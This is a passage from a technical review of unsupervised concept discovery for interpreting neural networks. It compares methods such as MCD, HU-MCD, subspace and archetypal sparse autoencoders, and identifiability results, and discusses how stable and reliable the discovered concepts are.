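with 6 from the concept and 4 from the leftover. Weight-based completeness divides the weight vector in the same way, into (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4), and compares squared lengths:

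completeness = 1 − |leftover part of w|² / |w|² = 1 − 16/25 = 0.36

The concept provides 60% of this patch's score, although its completeness is only 0.36. Only the percentage depends on the patch. For a patch with activation (0, 1, 3), the whole score of 12 comes from the leftover, and completeness is still 0.36.

MCD shows each concept in a photograph with two maps. The activation map shows how strongly the concept is present at each position, measured by the length of the concept's part of the activation. The relevance map shows the concept's contribution to the class score, which can be negative. For a patch with activation (0, 5, 0), the concept's part has a length of 5 but contributes nothing, because the second weight is 0. A concept can therefore be strongly present in a photograph but irrelevant to the class. To find out what a concept represents, users look at the activation maps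 of the test photographs in which it is strongest.

For the class "police van", five concepts reached a completeness of 0.5. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that the concepts represent the windows and livery, the livery alone, the blue lights, a building and the tyres. In the photograph they analyse, the first two contributed most to the class score. The leftover, which covered mainly the background, lowered the score even though it accounted for half of the squared length of w. A completeness of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the concepts provide half of a typical score.

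The contributions always add up to the class score, but this is weak evidence for the concepts. Kůr and colleagues show that this equality follows from exact reconstruction and a linear head, so it would also hold for randomly chosen subspaces together with their leftover.

Individual contributions can be misleading when concepts are nearly parallel. For example, if two concepts lie along (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), the activation (0, 1) can only be written as 10 times the second direction minus 9.95 times the first. With class weights (1, 1), the class score is 1, but the second concept contributes 10.95 and the first contributes −9.95. The activation maps would also show both concepts as strong, although the activation is nearly at a right angle to both directions. Large contributions with opposite signs are therefore a reason to check the angles between concepts.

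### Fewer concepts but more dimensions

Vielhaben and colleagues compared several versions of MCD on ten ImageNet classes, including zebra, container ship and police van. They used the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained with an improved procedure, and counted how many concepts each version needed to reach a completeness of 0.5. After finding the concepts, one version rotates each subspace in turn until it is perpendicular to the earlier ones.

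| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions (approx.) | Typical angle between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 210 | 68° |
| MCD, made perpendicular | 4.8 | 44.2 | 210 | 90° |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 200 | 48° |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | 90° |

The paper describes MCD as more concise because PCA needs 30 times as many concepts. But PCA needs about 30% fewer dimensions, so MCD's advantage comes from grouping dimensions into fewer concepts. This grouping is still useful if a person can understand a 44-dimensional subspace as one thing. If the subspace mixes several things, a count of 4.8 concepts makes the explanation look simpler than it is.

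MCD's completeness of 0.5 is roughly five times what a random subspace with the same number of dimensions would reach. In the layer's 2,048-dimensional space, a random subspace with r dimensions contains on average r/2,048 of the squared length of any fixed vector, which is about 0.10 for 210 dimensions. MCD's concepts are therefore clearly related to the class, although PCA reaches a higher completeness with the same number of dimensions.

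K-means needed the fewest concepts, but Vielhaben and colleagues prefer sparse subspace clustering because its concepts were narrower and easier to tell apart. They judged this themselves by looking at examples for three classes.

In the deletion test, accuracy with PCA and the perpendicular version of MCD stopped falling after the first concept was deleted, so each had found only one concept that mattered. Among the other methods, accuracy fell fastest with MCD, ahead of the k-means version and ACE. In one photograph of a golden retriever, MCD separated the head from the fur, but both perpendicular methods treated them as one concept.

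A likely reason is that the head and the fur share a component common to everything in the class. If concepts must be perpendicular, the first one includes the shared component and little is left for the second. Completeness depends only on the span of all the concepts together, so it is the same for MCD and its perpendicular version, and only the deletion test shows the difference between them.

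The comparison uses PCA under the name ICE, but ICE's recommended version uses NMF, which doesn't force concepts to be perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues found that people recognised NMF's concepts far more often than PCA's. The experiment therefore shows the harm of forcing concepts to be perpendicular more clearly than the benefit of giving them several dimensions. A comparison with NMF at the same total number of dimensions would test that benefit better.

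### A perfect score for one empty concept

The weight vector w can itself serve as a one-dimensional concept. This concept contains all of w, so the leftover part of w is zero and completeness is 1. It contributes the whole class score for every photograph, so the resulting explanation is only that the network classified a photograph as a police van because the police van score was high. Weight-based completeness, like accuracy-based completeness, must therefore be paired with a test of whether the concepts mean anything to people.

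The measure also doesn't depend on which activations occur. In the worked example, suppose the third number is 0 for every photograph of the class. The concept then accounts for the entire class score of each photograph, but its completeness is still 0.36.

The completeness score even depends on the units of each channel. Suppose we multiply the third number of every activation by 10 and divide its weight by 10. The model's outputs don't change, but the weights become (3, 0, 0.4), and the completeness of the same concept rises from 0.36 to 0.98. Comparing scores across networks therefore requires care, because their channels may have quite different scales.

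This matters for MCD's comparison of networks. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 on a standard ResNet-50, but only 0.49 on the ResNet-50 with the improved training, which has the same architecture. Swin-T, a vision transformer, reached 0.84. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less of the improved network's weights than three concepts covered of the standard network's.

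Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the improved network has a richer set of features. This is plausible, since its training objective allowed several labels per image. But the training may also have changed the scale of the channels, or spread the class weights over directions in which the photographs hardly vary. Measuring how much of the actual class scores the concepts account for would help to distinguish these explanations. The examples don't show which is right, because the paper describes the standard network's concepts as narrower than the improved network's in one paragraph and broader in the next.

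### HU-MCD and concepts people can recognise

The MCD paper didn't test whether people other than its authors could recognise the method's concepts. HU-MCD keeps MCD's subspaces and completeness measure, and takes its image regions from the Segment Anything Model. It starts with 400 training photographs per class, uses the finest segmentation available for each, and discards masks that cover less than 1% of the image.

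Grobrügge and colleagues included HU-MCD and MCD in the test where 41 people matched regions to one of five ACE concepts. The test covered the same ten classes. Participants also marked the concepts they recognised and described each in one or two words.

| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
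| Recognisable, with a description not given to another concept | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

Each person judged five examples per method, so the correct matches correspond to 144, 88 and 64 of 205 answers. Participants could mark up to three candidates or none, so the chance level may not be exactly 20%. HU-MCD's lead is still far too large to be due to chance.

MCD's concepts were recognisable more often than ACE's, but people matched them less accurately. Grobrügge and colleagues found that many of MCD's concepts within a class looked alike, so people could recognise each one but not tell them apart. People's descriptions of the concepts support this. Descriptions of the same MCD concept by different people scored 0.41 for word similarity, only slightly above the 0.38 for descriptions of different concepts. For HU-MCD the figures were 0.49 and 0.28. MCD had to find at least five concepts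 in every class, which may have added to the overlap.

The study therefore does not support the idea that subspaces make concepts easier to understand. HU-MCD and MCD both use subspaces but had very different results, and ACE, which uses single directions, did better than MCD. The segments more likely explain the difference, since a mask that follows the outline of a tyre is easy to match with other tyres, regardless of how the network uses them.

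Grobrügge and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests on 500 validation photographs. In the deletion test, accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with ACE or MCD. In the insertion test, HU-MCD was better than MCD in places and about equal elsewhere. HU-MCD's advantage is thus much clearer in how well people recognise its concepts than in how much the network relies on them.

One of HU-MCD's concepts for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. An analyst would want to find this kind of shortcut. *ConceptScope* (2025) says that HU-MCD tends to find whole objects and backgrounds, such as "airplane" and "sky", but misses textures, colours and subtypes. The sparse autoencoders in that paper found "military aircraft" and "landing" instead. This criticism is consistent with HU-MCD's use of object masks, but the paper supports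 it with examples rather than measurements. The paper also says that HU-MCD can't quantify how a concept relates to a class, which overlooks HU-MCD's relevance scores.

### Choosing subspaces by their relevance

MCD groups activations without using the head's response to them, so it can use up dimensions on patterns that have no effect on the network's output. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, include the head's response in the search for subspaces, which also lets them work at earlier layers.

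They calculate a vector c for each activation that describes how the class score responds to each of its numbers. For a linear head, c can simply be the weight vector. At earlier layers, it comes from a method for explaining single predictions, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. The relevance of a subspace is the dot product of two projections:

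relevance = (projection of φ(x)) · (projection of c)

With a linear head and perpendicular subspaces, this equals MCD's contribution.

The first of the two methods, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. Suppose the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1) are equally common and the head uses only the second number, so c = (0, 1). PCA without mean subtraction returns the first axis, where the activations are largest, but the relevance of that axis is always zero. PRCA returns the second axis, which accounts for the whole class score.

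Their second method divides the entire activation space into a fixed number of perpendicular subspaces. Its objective favors subspaces that are each highly relevant to some images, with relevance balanced among them. For the class "basketball" in a VGG-16 network, four subspaces roughly corresponded to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. ACE had also identified jerseys as important for this class.

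The balance may explain why requiring concepts to be perpendicular caused less trouble here than in MCD, where one perpendicular concept received nearly all the relevance. But the method always returns the number of subspaces it is given, so if a network relied on one feature, a search that rewards balance could split that feature into several pieces.

Chormai and colleagues tested both methods on 50 ImageNet classes. They removed small patches from photographs in order of relevance and measured how quickly the class score fell, with lower numbers for a faster fall. For one VGG-16 network, the result was 5.36 for a single relevant direction, 5.97 for the full activation, 7.92 for PCA and 9.28 for a random direction. One well-chosen direction was therefore enough to locate the important patches.

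The test with four subspaces removed the top patches for each subspace together. The second method scored 2.81 and random subspaces scored 4.07. A version that ignored the head's response scored 3.20, about two thirds of the way from the random score to the second method's. On NFNet-F0, a newer network, the two versions scored the same. Including the response helps, but the structure of the activations seems to provide most of the separation. Another limitation is that the subspaces at earlier layers depend on the method used to calculate c. Vielhaben and colleagues see MCD's independence from such methods as an advantage.

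### Finding subspaces in language models

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides a language model's activation space into subspaces with a method called neighbour distance minimisation. The method relies on many properties of a text being mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". If all possible previous words share one subspace, a text's activation in that subspace should be close to those of other texts with the same previous word. If the subspace also contains part of another property, such as the topic, texts have to match on both to be close, so the nearest neighbour tends to be further away.

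The method starts with small perpendicular subspaces, usually of 32 dimensions, and rotates them to reduce the average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour. It merges two subspaces if they still share a lot of information. In an artificial example with 40 features compressed into 12 dimensions, the method almost perfectly recovered the two exclusive groups the features belonged to.

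Huang and Hahn tested GPT-2 on five pieces of information whose role in the model earlier research had established, such as the previous word or the starting year in a comparison of dates. They replaced the activation in one subspace at a time with its value from another text and measured the change in the output. Ideally, each piece of information should affect the output through only one subspace. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one has nearly all of the effect. The average was 0.71 for the new method, 0.56 for clusters of sparse autoencoder directions, 0.38 for the better version of PCA and 0.21 for random subspaces.

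The evidence is encouraging, although the researchers chose the method's settings by their results on these same tests. In two of the five tests, the autoencoder clusters also did better before any correction for subspace size. For one occurrence of the word "a", four subspaces represented the current word, the previous word "under", the position in the text and the topic of permission.

They then applied the method to two larger models, using texts that contradict facts the models learned in training. One text states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model must then complete the same sentence. It can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one subspace with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions affected recall but not copying, and another with 64 dimensions affected copying. The models' full mechanisms for this task are unknown, so the subspaces may cover only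 part of them. The method also assumes that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular, and MCD's results on images give some reason to doubt this.

### Sparse autoencoders with groups of directions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each concept one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) explains why this can split a concept with several dimensions into many pieces. Suppose a concept's activations form a circle and the autoencoder may use only one direction at a time. Even if scores can be negative, it needs 16 evenly spaced directions to keep the error below 10% of the circle's radius, and 158 to keep it below 1%. Two directions used together would reproduce the circle exactly.

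The usual penalty on the sum of the scores encourages splitting even when the autoencoder is allowed to use both directions. To represent the point (0.71, 0.71) with the two axes, it needs two scores of 0.71, which sum to about 1.41. With an extra direction along the diagonal, it needs only a single score of 1. The extra direction lowers the penalty although it adds nothing to the span. The same is true of any other diagonal direction, so the dictionary tends to fill up with near-duplicates.

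Dalili and Mahdavi therefore arrange the directions in groups and let the autoencoder switch whole groups on or off. They compared this design with three standard types of autoencoder on GPT-2. All four had 24,576 directions, which the grouped version divided into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active at a time.

| Measure | Grouped | Best standard type |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |
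| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| A concept's representation taken over by other units | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The groups kept related information together, as intended, but they reconstructed activations slightly less well and were harder to describe in words. The second result partly reflects how the test chose its units. For the standard types, it used up to six directions that were good at detecting the whole family, which may not be the best at distinguishing its members, whereas for a group of six it used every direction in the group.

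A group can also cover several concepts. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't identify meaningful axes within it, and that they often rely on manual inspection to interpret it. Their proof that one group recovers the right subspace applies to a single concept with evenly spread activations, not to the mixtures in a real model.

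*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to MCD. It divides the activation space into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and a 10-dimensional subspace for the variation around it. An important difference is that MCD's subspaces all pass through the origin. In Llama-3.1-8B, one region covered films, and its directions separated genres. Another covered the word "National" in different contexts.

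Moving activations towards a region's centre usually steered the model's output better than using a sparse autoencoder's direction. This result supports the regions more than the subspaces, because the centre is a single point. In a separate test of where a model stores particular information, the method beat a strong supervised baseline on five of eight tasks. As with the grouped autoencoder, the axes within each subspace are arbitrary, because rotating them doesn't change the fit. Any names for individual axes therefore need separate evidence.

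### Removing a subspace

An analyst can test whether a subspace contains a concept by removing the subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi did this in Mistral-7B, on prompts that the model would normally complete with the name of a month. Removing the month subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing random directions had no effect. For weekdays, the probability fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. The subspaces clearly affect the output, but the remaining probability of over 40% suggests that the model also has the information elsewhere.

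*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar problem with subspaces meant to represent the language of a text. A linear classifier could still identify the language after these subspaces were removed. The most prominent subspaces also didn't reliably have the most influence on the model's behaviour. The edit that seemed to improve reasoning most also made the model stop answering in the requested language, so at least part of the gain may have come from switching to an easier language.

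## Whether discovery finds the same concepts, and the right ones

Two different sets of concepts can rebuild the same activations equally well. A method can therefore score very well on reconstruction or completeness without finding the concepts the network uses, and a second run may return a different set. To choose between the sets, a method needs further assumptions about the concepts, the network or the images.

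### Many dictionaries with the same reconstruction

Factorisation writes a table of activations as T = SC, where S holds the concept scores and C the concept directions. For any invertible matrix A,

T = SC = (SA)(A⁻¹C)

Multiplying the score table S by an invertible matrix A, and the dictionary C by A⁻¹, gives new scores SA and a new dictionary A⁻¹C whose product is still T. Suppose the directions are (2, 1) for "tyre" and (1, 3) for "logo", and a patch has a tyre score of 3 and a logo score of 1. Its activation is 3 × (2, 1) + 1 × (1, 3) = (7, 6). Now let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new directions are (1, −2) and (1, 3), the new scores are 3 and 4, and the activation is again (7, 6).

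The two dictionaries explain the prediction differently. With head weights (1, 1), the class score is 13 in both cases:

| Directions | Scores | Contributions to the class score |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre (2, 1) and logo (1, 3) | 3 and 1 | 9 and 4 |
| Tyre minus logo (1, −2) and logo (1, 3) | 3 and 4 | −3 and 16 |

The tyre matters most with the first dictionary, but with the second, the logo contributes more than the whole class score and the other concept lowers it. Both dictionaries span the same space, so we can't use reconstruction error or completeness to determine which explanation is right.

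A constraint that fits the data can narrow the choice to one dictionary. Non-negative factorisation rules out the second dictionary because of the −2, but it still allows the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give this patch the scores 7 and 6. If some patches show only a tyre, a sparse method, which prefers few active concepts, would choose the first dictionary because such a patch needs one score there and two in the second. But if tyres and logos always appeared together, sparsity could favour a single direction for the pair. No algorithm can avoid this dependence on assumptions.

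The same limit applies to non-linear methods. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied networks meant to give each factor of a picture, such as the colour or size of a shape, its own dimension. They proved that for any set of two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many other sets would produce the same distribution of pictures, with every new factor depending on all the old ones. For example, if two independent factors follow the same normal distribution, rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives two mixed factors with the same joint distribution. A method trained only on the pictures can't determine which pair generated them.

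The theorem covers arbitrary data, so it leaves open whether real images have structure that a method could use. Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without the true labels. These models learned their representations from scratch, while concept discovery starts from a trained network. But an analyst who has run a discovery method ten times still has the same difficulty choosing among the results.

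### Assumptions that make concepts recoverable

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out when discovery is guaranteed to succeed. In their set-up, a list z of hidden factors generates each image, and the layer stores an invertible linear mixture of them, φ(x) = Dz. A method identifies the factors if it must return a separate direction for each one. Order and scale don't matter, since doubling a direction and halving its scores changes nothing of substance. They adapted two classical theorems and proved two new ones:

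| Method | Factors | Directions in the layer | What the method looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | At right angles | Uncorrelated scores |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, at most one normally distributed | Any | Independent scores |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | Any distribution | Any | Scores that respond to separate pixels |
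| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | Any distribution | Any | Scores whose pixel gradients are at right angles |

PCA and ICA can't recover correlated factors, because PCA returns uncorrelated components and ICA assumes independent ones. Suppose birds with long wings also tend to have long beaks, with a correlation of 0.6 and equal variances. PCA must return uncorrelated scores, so it can't return wing length and beak length. It returns their sum, roughly "overall size", and their difference. More photographs of the same kind of birds would make the estimates of this sum and difference more precise, but PCA still wouldn't recover the original factors.

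Correlations like this are common, and analysts are often looking for them. Leemann and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, because most jack-o'-lantern photographs have dark backgrounds. An explanation that combined the dark background and the lantern into one concept would hide the cause of the error.

DMA and IMA use how factors change an image rather than how often they occur together. In a picture with two pixels, for example, wing length might change only the first pixel and beak length only the second. If the layer stores the sum and difference of the pixel values, the gradients of these two stored values with respect to the pixels are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each depends on both pixels. DMA finds combinations that respond to separate pixels, in this case by adding and subtracting the stored values, which gives the gradients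 (2, 0) and (0, 2). This recovers wing length and beak length without using the correlation between them.

IMA would fail here, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. It needs a second picture in which the factors' relative effects differ. If wing length changes its pixel twice as much in that picture, the gradients of the stored scores become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which are not at right angles, so IMA can reject the mixture. IMA needs this extra condition, but it allows factors that affect the same pixels, such as a bar's colour and width.

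Both methods also assume that the network is unaffected by any change to the image that the factors couldn't have caused. Real classifiers surely violate this assumption to some extent. DMA's requirement that the factors affect separate pixels is demanding too, because a factor like darkness, from the traffic light example, changes almost every pixel in a photograph.

Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on images with known factors. They scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each discovered concept predicts exactly one factor and each factor has its own concept. On two artificial data sets built to satisfy or break the conditions, the results matched the theory. DMA recovered the factors perfectly when they changed separate pixels, but only IMA succeeded when the factors overlapped.

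The next test used Shapes3D, pictures of simple objects that vary in six factors, such as floor colour and orientation. Leemann and colleagues correlated two factors at a time and trained four kinds of autoencoder designed to separate factors. DMA gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases and improved on the autoencoder's own dimensions by up to 29%. PCA made the result worse in all 12. However, DMA's scores were still only 0.51 to 0.75, partly because the autoencoders didn't store every factor linearly.

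Their test on a classifier is closer to ordinary concept discovery, and its results are weaker. With no correlation, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA only 0.37. When floor and background colour were correlated, DMA scored highest at all three strengths tested (0.39 to 0.44), but PCA or ICA was within 0.04 each time. The classes depended on only four of the six factors, so keeping information about the other two would have helped little with classification, which may have lowered all the scores.

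Nobody knows the true factors for a ResNet-50 trained on bird photographs, but DMA's concepts usually matched the data set's labelled attributes more closely than PCA's and ICA's concepts did. One DMA concept ordered the birds from black to white. DMA's concepts also compared well with those from ACE and the method of Yeh and colleagues, neither of which has a recovery guarantee.

These theorems concern the factors that generated the images. A network may store a factor such as floor colour and never use it, so even perfect recovery wouldn't show that the concept matters for a prediction.

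### How much dictionaries change between runs

When the right concepts are unknown, an analyst can still check whether a method finds the same ones each time it is run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 directions on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B. The runs differed only in their random starting values, yet they shared just 30% of their directions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the directions an autoencoder finds are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

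Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which directions change between runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, again varying only the starting values. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest scores (here 64) and sets the rest to zero. They counted a direction as recurring in another run if that run had a direction within about 46 degrees of it, which is a generous criterion. About 52% of the 16,384 directions recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

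The unstable directions mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of word fragments on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they more often responded to particular strings of letters. Removing unstable directions did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. This is reassuring for an analyst who wants the main concepts, but a rare direction can still be important in the few texts where it is active.

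Longer training didn't solve the problem. The share of unstable directions fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion word fragments. The type of autoencoder made a larger difference:

| Autoencoder | Average active directions | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty on the scores | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
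| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per direction | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The standard type was much more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. JumpReLU reconstructed them as well as the larger TopK version did and had a third as many unstable directions, although it used more directions at a time. Much of the instability therefore comes from the choice of algorithm.

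Some of the remaining instability seems to arise because different sets of directions can span the same subspace. The unstable directions from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, even though few of the individual directions matched. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with directions of their own and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. Different runs found the 80 almost every time, but a direction for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in a plane are heavily redundant, so an autoencoder can describe the plane in many equally good ways.

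In GPT-2, the unstable directions were spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so some of the overlap between runs would occur by chance. The artificial example shows that shared subspaces can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it. Where a shared subspace is the cause, it makes more sense to report the subspace than to keep searching for the correct directions inside it.

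Checking stability also reveals a failure that scoring written descriptions can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, few directions recurred between runs, but automatically written descriptions of the directions could still score well.

### Anchoring the dictionary to real activations

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes dictionaries more stable by restricting where a direction can lie. It first summarises the activations with 32,000 k-means centres, then requires every direction to be a weighted average of these centres, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If the only centres were (2, 10) and (10, 2), for instance, a direction could be (6, 6) or (4, 8), but not (10, −2). The relaxed version also allows a small deviation from the average, because the centres don't include the most extreme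 activations.

To measure stability, they match the directions of two runs one to one as closely as possible and average the cosines of the angles between them. A value of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical. These are the results for DINOv2, a large vision model, over four runs:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Standard autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.710 |
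| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The archetypal version was about as stable as convex NMF, a form of non-negative factorisation, and rebuilt activations almost as accurately as the TopK autoencoder. The improvement in stability is large, but the restriction may not explain all of it. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the k-means centres. If all four runs used the same centres, they also started from the same dictionary, which would make them agree more even without the restriction.

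A stable method can still find the wrong concepts. PCA returns the same directions every time, but in the ICE experiments people found its concepts the hardest to recognise. Fel and colleagues therefore added two tests of correctness. The first measures how closely the directions match the class weight vectors of the model's last layer. For a ResNet-50 with the largest dictionary, the average match rose from 0.31 with TopK to 0.62. But a class weight vector is uninformative as a concept, as in the MCD example, so directions may score well on this test and still be of little use to the analyst.

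The second test used collages of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. Each method had to learn as many concepts as there were objects in the set, and a good method would give every object its own concept. On DINOv2, TopK detected the objects with 81% accuracy and the relaxed archetypal version with 94%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK result is weaker than it looks. The archetypal result is good evidence that the restriction helps to find the right concepts in this setting. As in Yeh and colleagues' test with artificial shapes, though, the methods were given the correct number of concepts in advance.

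Gerasimov and colleagues also aimed for stability, but they did so by pooling the directions from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping those that recurred most often and retraining briefly. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires training several autoencoders to get one, and it can't recover concepts that every run misses.

### Testing directions by changing them

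Interventions test whether a direction affects the output by changing the activation along it and running the rest of the network. Testing a concept this way requires the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Pahde and colleagues showed that this direction can differ from the one that best detects the concept. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) call these the encoding and decoding directions and find both without concept labels.

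The method groups patch activations by direction and trains a linear detector for each group, which gives the decoding directions. It estimates a concept's encoding direction from how the activation changes as the detector's output rises, using only patches where the detector finds the concept. One training term keeps each detector from responding to the encoding directions of other concepts. Another moves activations to the decision boundary of every detector and favors solutions for which the network head's class prediction is then uncertain too.

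On artificial data with three known concepts, the method recovered both directions for each concept almost perfectly. The data followed the method's own assumptions, so this mainly confirms that the training works. For real networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues gradually changed photographs to raise a detector's output and recorded the direction in which the activation moved. This direction was within about 46 degrees of the encoding direction in about 90% of cases. The test shows that the two directions in a pair usually belong together, but a pair that represents a mixture of concepts could also pass.

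The detectors were also compared with human labels for objects, scenes, materials and textures. In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, on average 83% of the patches a detector picked out showed the labelled concept, compared with 67% for NMF and 25% for PCA. But the detectors found only 22% of the patches that had the concept. The network was also less sensitive to the new directions (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those from NMF (0.69) or PCA (0.73). This measure averages over all classes, so a specific concept such as "batter's box", which should affect only a few of them, gets a lower score. In VGG-16, the new directions had the most influence.

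The ResNet-18 classified one photograph as "driveway" with 69% confidence. When Doumanoglou and colleagues replaced "road" with "building" in the activation, the prediction changed to "apartment building" with 22% confidence. When they instead replaced "building" with "airplane", it changed to "runway" with 57% confidence. These changes make sense, but they come from a single photograph, and removing a concept without adding another never changed the predicted class.

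A test with chess pieces provides stronger evidence because the researchers planted the concept. They trained a small network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, and printed the word "rook" on half of the rook images. The network classified 93% of clean test images correctly. When every test image carried the word, it classified every piece as a rook and accuracy fell to 34%. With the number of concepts set to six, one detector found the word, and its encoding direction almost exactly matched a direction calculated from labelled images (a cosine of 0.99).

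Subtracting this direction wherever the detector found the word raised accuracy on the marked images from 34% to 65% without retraining, and lowered accuracy on clean images by only one point. Nine of ten random directions brought no improvement, and the tenth raised accuracy by 15 points. The decoding direction didn't help, so the choice between the two directions matters in practice. Accuracy on marked images was still far below the 92% on clean ones, so the correction either left some of the word's effect in place or damaged other information.

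Intervening on the activations can't by itself show which dictionary is right. In the example with tyres and logos, adding (2, 1) to the activation raises the class score by 3, and adding the mixed direction (1, −2) lowers it by 1. Both effects match what the dictionaries predict. To find out which direction is the tyre, someone has to compare images that differ only in the tyre, as in the chess experiment, where the images differed only in the printed word. Better algorithms can find good candidates, but identifying the tyre direction requires information from outside the activations.

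### Changing a concept's score without changing the network

The TCAV score depends on the example images as well as the network, so someone can manipulate it by changing only those images. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) changed each colour value in the examples by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They chose changes that moved the examples' activations towards the average activation of unrelated images. The network, its predictions and the zebra photographs stayed the same.

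Brown and Kvinge measured the average sensitivity of the zebra score to "striped" instead of the share of positive values. At four layers of GoogLeNet, this average was between 0.66 and 0.90 with the original examples and between 0.17 and 0.44 with the altered ones. An analyst who didn't know about the attack might conclude that stripes hardly matter to how the network classifies zebras. The attack can also make an irrelevant concept look important. After they altered pictures of corgis to move their activations towards those of honeycomb textures, "corgi" scored higher for the class "honeycomb" at every layer tested.

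The attacker doesn't need access to the network under study. Changes calculated for GoogLeNet also lowered the score for stripes in two other networks, at all but one of the layers tested. Even without an attacker, random noise in the examples reduced the sensitivity at one GoogLeNet layer from 0.90 to 0.62.

Brown and Kvinge didn't attack automatic discovery, which needs no hand-picked examples. But ACE still computes TCAV scores from image segments, so altered photographs could plausibly mislead it in the same way. Unlike the choice between equally good dictionaries, this weakness has practical remedies. An analyst can take examples from several independent sources, check that the scores agree, and add a little noise to see whether the scores change.

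## How far unsupervised concepts reach on ImageNet

In 2021, there was good reason to doubt that unsupervised methods could find concepts in data as varied as ImageNet. Networks that split pictures into objects and parts without labels worked on artificial scenes of simple shapes, but none had learned how parts make up wholes in realistic photographs. One such network, the stacked capsule autoencoder, found only stroke-like fragments in photographs of house numbers. It finds structures that recur often, but real objects of the same kind vary a lot in appearance. Discovered concepts were also hard to evaluate, because people mostly label the objects they need for a task. A network might find a real concept, such as the lighting of a room, with no label to check it against.

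Those networks were designed to represent each object or part separately. ACE, MCD and similar methods only look for concepts in a classifier that has already been trained, so their success doesn't settle the original doubt.

Many papers have since reported concept discovery "on ImageNet", but the phrase can refer to three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a method can explain an ImageNet classifier one class at a time. A stronger claim is that a single set of concepts explains how the classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes. The strongest is that people can still understand a set large enough to do this.

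### One class at a time

Researchers have established the weakest claim. Zhang and colleagues factorised activations for every ImageNet class in 2020, although most other studies covered far fewer classes:

| Study | Classes | Analysed | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues | 100 | Separately | Up to 25 per class |
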